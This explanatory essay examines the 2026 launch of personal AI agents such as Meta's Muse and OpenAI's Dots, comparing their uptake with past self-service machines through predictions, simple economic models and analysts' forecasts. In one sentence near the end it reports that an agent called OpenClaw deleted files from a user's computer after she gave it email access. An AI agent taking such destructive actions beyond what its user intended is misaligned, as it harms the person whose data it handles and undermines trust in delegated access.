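Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes software with its own cloud computer that can fill in forms, send emails, book travel and negotiate, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. People can message it in a separate app or in WhatsApp. Most can use it free, while heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

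OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that handle ongoing tasks. At first, only subscribers to some of its more expensive plans could have one, but on 2 December the company added Dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

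Both companies began by letting people choose. Users had to create an agent, connect it to their email or other accounts, and set limits on what it could do there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list Dots as off by default on the Enterprise plan in September, but nine weeks later the company announced that they were on by default. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported instead that Enterprise customers could try them free until 13 January, when the default would change. Either way, the new default probably removes a decision by the employer's administrators, though employees may still have to create an agent themselves. OpenAI also redesigned its phone app around Dots, with a button in the bar at the bottom of the screen.

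Muse asks users before it sends an email or buys something, and they decide for each app whether Muse may only read or also act. A second program, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Users can look through a log of Muse's actions and withdraw its access. But Meta may train its AI models on their interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

Dots can pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check, such as a fingerprint scan, for every purchase. But Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects people to hand over more control in time. Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, was blunter, saying in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* that users have to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access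 to more".

OpenAI gave more cautious advice about an earlier agent. In its help page *ChatGPT agent*, it advised people to connect only the apps a task needed and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything." An agent that looks for ways to help before the user asks needs standing permission much like that request. It will also read messages from people who gave it no permission. Privacy International raised this problem with OpenAI's earlier agent in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, asking what happens to data about the user's family or employer.

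In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than ten million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. About a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200.

These figures are better evidence of willing use than the billion people Meta counts for Meta AI, because people had to set Muse up and can still shop without it. But Meta subsidises Muse, and people use it for free. Zuckerberg said that Muse needs a lot of computing power and that Meta's other businesses allow the company to expand before Muse makes a profit. The figures therefore probably overstate how many people would pay what Muse costs to run.

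The number of users also depends on what counts as use, since an agent that makes unprompted suggestions can have users who never ask it for anything. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data showing that more than three million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than four million used it "in some way".

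### Five predictions

If firms treat their agents as they treated earlier machines, the history suggests five things to expect:

| What happened before | Prediction for agents | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| First Chicago charged for tellers, and Norwegian banks made cheques expensive long before they disappeared | A price gap opens before the human channel closes | A fee for reaching a person, or a discount for staying with the agent |
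| Citibank kept its tellers for larger accounts, and full-service petrol cost more | Human service survives as a premium | Direct lines to staff that come with expensive accounts |
| Shops cut back self-checkout, partly because of theft | Firms bring people back where mistakes or fraud are expensive | Staff returning for disputes and large payments, with the agent kept for the rest |
| Dutch rail passengers minded a machine less when they could turn to an employee | Attitudes improve if the agent works and a person is within reach | People who keep choosing the agent when a person is just as easy to reach |
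| California passed its law on reaching a person years after the largest banks had chatbots | Laws arrive after agents have become normal | Rules to protect people without an agent, some years after launch |

Companies have so far used price to attract people to agents. OpenAI didn't count use of Dots toward its subscribers' usage limits for the first month, and Meta charges most people nothing for its agent. Such offers can end abruptly, as when Microsoft began requiring a licence for Copilot inside Word. A fee for speaking to a person would be a much clearer sign that companies are pushing people onto agents, and California's new law doesn't forbid one.

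The evidence that human service will survive is stronger than the evidence that it will go to the rich. Gartner reported in April 2026 that 85% of 321 surveyed customer service leaders were widening the duties of their human agents as AI took over simpler contacts. The survey doesn't show which customers get to speak to those agents. Commonwealth Bank sends people who seem distressed to a specialist, so a customer's need may matter as much as their account balance.

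Human labour can also survive where users don't see it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, describes internal posts showing that contractors had placed some of the phone calls people requested through Muse. Meta staff raised privacy concerns. A user who gives her account number to a program hasn't clearly agreed to give it to a stranger, even if the stranger handles the call better.

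Klarna and Commonwealth Bank have already brought back human staff after problems with service. OpenAI also quickly moved away from Instant Checkout, a feature it launched in autumn 2025, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Inquisitr gives no reason, so this is only weak support for the prediction about errors and fraud, but the replacement a year later came with a check on every purchase.

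It is harder to tell whether attitudes improve with experience. Zuckerberg said that among the earliest adopters, retention seemed to get better the longer people used Muse. A firm could see the same pattern even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose half of new users are keen and 95% of them stay each week, while only 50% of the others do. The share of remaining users who stay would rise from 72.5% in the first week to 79.5% in the second and 85% in the third, only because the less keen users leave faster.

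Ortiz doubted that agents were useful until she tapped the Dots tab on her phone at random and its unprompted observations won her over. Her experience shows how much difference a prominent button can make.

Most customers who find AI helpful also want to be able to reach a person. Davison (2026) reports in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* that half of the customers in Gartner's early 2026 survey said generative AI made customer service easier, and 87% called an option to reach a person essential. At least 37% must have held both views, which is consistent with the prediction that a fallback makes people more willing to use a machine.

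European law affected personal agents earlier than the history of self-service suggests. OpenAI kept Dots out of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland until 2 December because regulatory approvals took longer there, so people in those countries waited about nine weeks. The delay was short, and approval to launch a product does not give people a right to do without it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

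Self-checkout moved work from the cashier to the shopper, but an agent can reduce the work for both. This is the best reason to expect people to welcome agents more than they welcomed self-checkout.

The user still has to supervise, however. Suppose that finding and buying something takes ten minutes, and checking an agent's choice takes two. The agent saves eight minutes when it is right. If one purchase in ten is wrong and each mistake takes 30 minutes to undo, the average saving is:

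8 − (0.1 × 30) = 5 minutes

If more than about 27% of an AI agent's purchases are wrong, a user who checks them would save time by shopping herself. She could skip the checking, but then she might miss the mistakes. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without thinking, which is why Muse goes ahead with low-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

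Agents also spread much faster than machines. Self-service took 23 years to go from about 1% of American petrol stations to 80%, because each owner had to change the pumps. OpenAI needed nine weeks to reverse a default for its Enterprise customers. People therefore have less time to get used to a change, organise against it or ask for a law. But a firm can undo a software change just as quickly, whereas a bank that has sold its branch rarely buys another. A software company could give the old version back to a random sample of users and see how many kept it, which is close to Elster's test of whether people have learned to like something or only adapted to it.

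A cash machine in 1990 did roughly the same job as one in 1980, so customers who had tried one knew what to expect. Agents improve from month to month. Zuckerberg said that a stronger model, Muse Wonder, had raised the quality of Muse and the share of users who stayed. Someone who gave up on an agent in the spring may be wrong about it by the autumn, and surveys of attitudes go out of date just as quickly. This gives firms a better reason than supermarkets had to ask people to try again. It also complicates permission, because the access a user grants to a limited agent passes to a much more capable one after an update.

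An AI agent's mistake can also do far more damage than a self-checkout's, which might be charging twice for a carton of milk. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that another agent, OpenClaw, had deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios.

The information that makes an agent useful also makes it harder to leave. Muse stores a user's friends' dietary restrictions and the recipes she saved on Instagram. If she switches to another agent, she may have to give it all this information again. The American bank customers who paid their bills online were less likely to leave their bank, seemingly for a similar reason, although they were no more satisfied than other customers.

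Finally, the company that supplies a personal agent isn't the one that saves on wages when people use it. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases that Muse helps arrange. It expects Muse eventually to bring in more than the several hundred dollars a year it now earns from the average American user. Meta will therefore earn a fee when Muse finds a user something to buy, but not when it persuades her that she doesn't need it. Supermarkets had no comparable reason to care what shoppers scanned at a self-checkout.

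### Pressure without a push

Muse can phone a company's customer service line for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Phone menus put people off partly because waiting is tiresome, and software doesn't get tired of waiting.

This could upset the economics of hassle. In the earlier invented example, a firm owed 1,000 callers $30 each but paid out only $18,000, because persisting cost them up to $50 and 400 gave up. Now suppose that half the callers have agents that persist at no cost to them:

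- All 500 callers with agents get their money, as do 60% of the others, or 300 people. The firm pays 800 × $30 = $24,000.
- The firm then makes the process twice as tiresome, so that persisting costs a person up to $100. The agents don't mind, but only 30% of the people without agents now persist, or 150. The firm pays 650 × $30 = $19,500.

The firm has recovered most of its loss, and callers without an agent are half as likely to get their refund as before. Nobody told them to use an agent, but they are now much worse off without one. If every caller had an agent, the hassle would save the firm nothing, and the firm might as well drop it. People without agents could therefore be worst off while only some callers have them. Firms would also need another way to stop false claims, since the hassle wouldn't stop agents from filing those either.

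These calls would make firms' figures even harder to interpret. If Muse phones a bank's voice bot and the two programs settle a disputed fee, the bank can record the call as contained even though the customer never spoke to its bot.

Some businesses are trying to keep agents out. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, will delete the accounts of people who use them. A ban might help diners, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Two hundred people each want one of a restaurant's 40 tables. A table is worth $50 to each of them, and using an agent costs $5 in fees and lost privacy. Agents always book faster than people.

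| Who uses an agent | Average gain with an agent | Average gain without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $10 |
| 20 people | $45 | $5.56 |
| Everybody | $5 | – |

Each diner does better by getting an agent, but once everyone has one, they all have the same one-in-five chance as before and are $5 worse off. TikTok users described a similar trap when they said they would pay for everyone to quit. Diners are trapped because agents can't create more tables. But if booking in person also took $6 worth of each diner's time, the average gain without agents would be only $4, and diners would be slightly better off if they all had agents.

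Economists call it a network effect when the value of a product depends on how many other people use it. This can put pressure on people even where nothing is scarce. Let *n* be the share of other people who have agents, and suppose that dealing with firms is worth this much a month to someone:

- Without an agent: 10 − 6*n* dollars
- With an agent: 7 + 2*n* dollars

In a simple model, a customer's service is worth 7 + 2*n* dollars with an AI agent and 10 − 6*n* dollars without one, where *n* is the share of other customers who have agents. The value without an agent falls as *n* grows because firms cut their phone lines and staff to suit their other customers. When nobody else has an agent, she is $3 better off without one. She switches once *n* passes 37.5%. When everybody has an agent, hers is worth $9 and doing without is worth $4, so she uses it willingly, although she was better off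 with the $10 she had at the start.

The 2*n* is a real benefit, because her agent can do more when it can deal with other people's agents. The 6*n* is the penalty for staying out. Usage figures rise in the same way whichever one causes people to switch. Zuckerberg emphasises the benefit. He wants a large "Muse network" because he thinks billions of agents working together will get more done for people and businesses.

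The penalty for not using an agent still seems small. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers ban agents, and OpenAI says that businesses can accept its agents' payments with their existing systems. The payments company Stripe says that Muse can pay directly at more than a million businesses that accept Stripe's Link service and use a single-use card at others. But OpenAI also asks websites to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident, and it says that payment and risk systems need to recognise agents' legitimate purchases. A price, an appointment or a support line that only an agent can reach would be the sign that indirect pressure has arrived.

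### What forecasters expect

Gartner has published several forecasts about firms that replace staff with AI:

| Source | Forecast | By |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2025 | Half of the organisations that expected to cut customer service staff significantly will abandon those plans | 2027 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Half of the companies that put staff cuts down to AI will rehire for similar work under different job titles | 2027 |
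| Gartner, March 2026 | More than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending without an equivalent cut in staff | 2028 |
| Gartner, October 2026 | Firms will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they overhaul their workforce planning | 2029 |

None of these dates has passed, but Gartner's surveys allow an early check. Gartner found in October 2025 that 20% of 321 service leaders had cut staff because of AI. A newer survey of 275 leaders put the figure at 21%, with an average cut of 16.7%, as reported by Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*. With samples of this size, the true change could be anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven. If the firms that made cuts were no larger than the rest, AI had removed about 3.5% of the jobs across all the firms surveyed:

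21% × 16.7% ≈ 3.5%

In the April 2026 release, a higher share of leaders, 31%, had made frontline layoffs because of AI or planned to by March 2027. If they all go ahead, the share reporting cuts should soon rise well above 21%. If it stays at 21%, many of them will have dropped their plans, as Gartner predicted in June 2025. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions.

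The forecasts about rehiring will be harder to check. A new employee with a different job title may be replacing someone the firm dismissed or doing a new job. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, also said that wider economic conditions, not just automation, had influenced most recent cuts. A firm that blamed AI for cuts it would have made anyway might rehire when business improves, and the forecast would come true even if AI hadn't failed. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are clearer examples of firms changing their minds about AI, but two well-known cases can't show whether the figure will be nearer 50% or 10%.

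Older forecasts, such as the supermarket chain's unfulfilled plan to make half its new checkouts self-service, are a reason for some caution about the AI companies' plans. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years, and Muse's first ten million users are 1% of a billion.

Firms have often pressured customers to use self-service only after the willing ones had switched. Three-quarters of First Chicago's transactions already took place without a teller when it introduced its teller fee, and many British bank branches closed after most of their customers had stopped visiting. Meta and OpenAI are still finding plenty of willing users. If the pattern holds, firms will introduce fees for doing without an agent, and defaults that are hard to undo, when the number of willing users stops growing.
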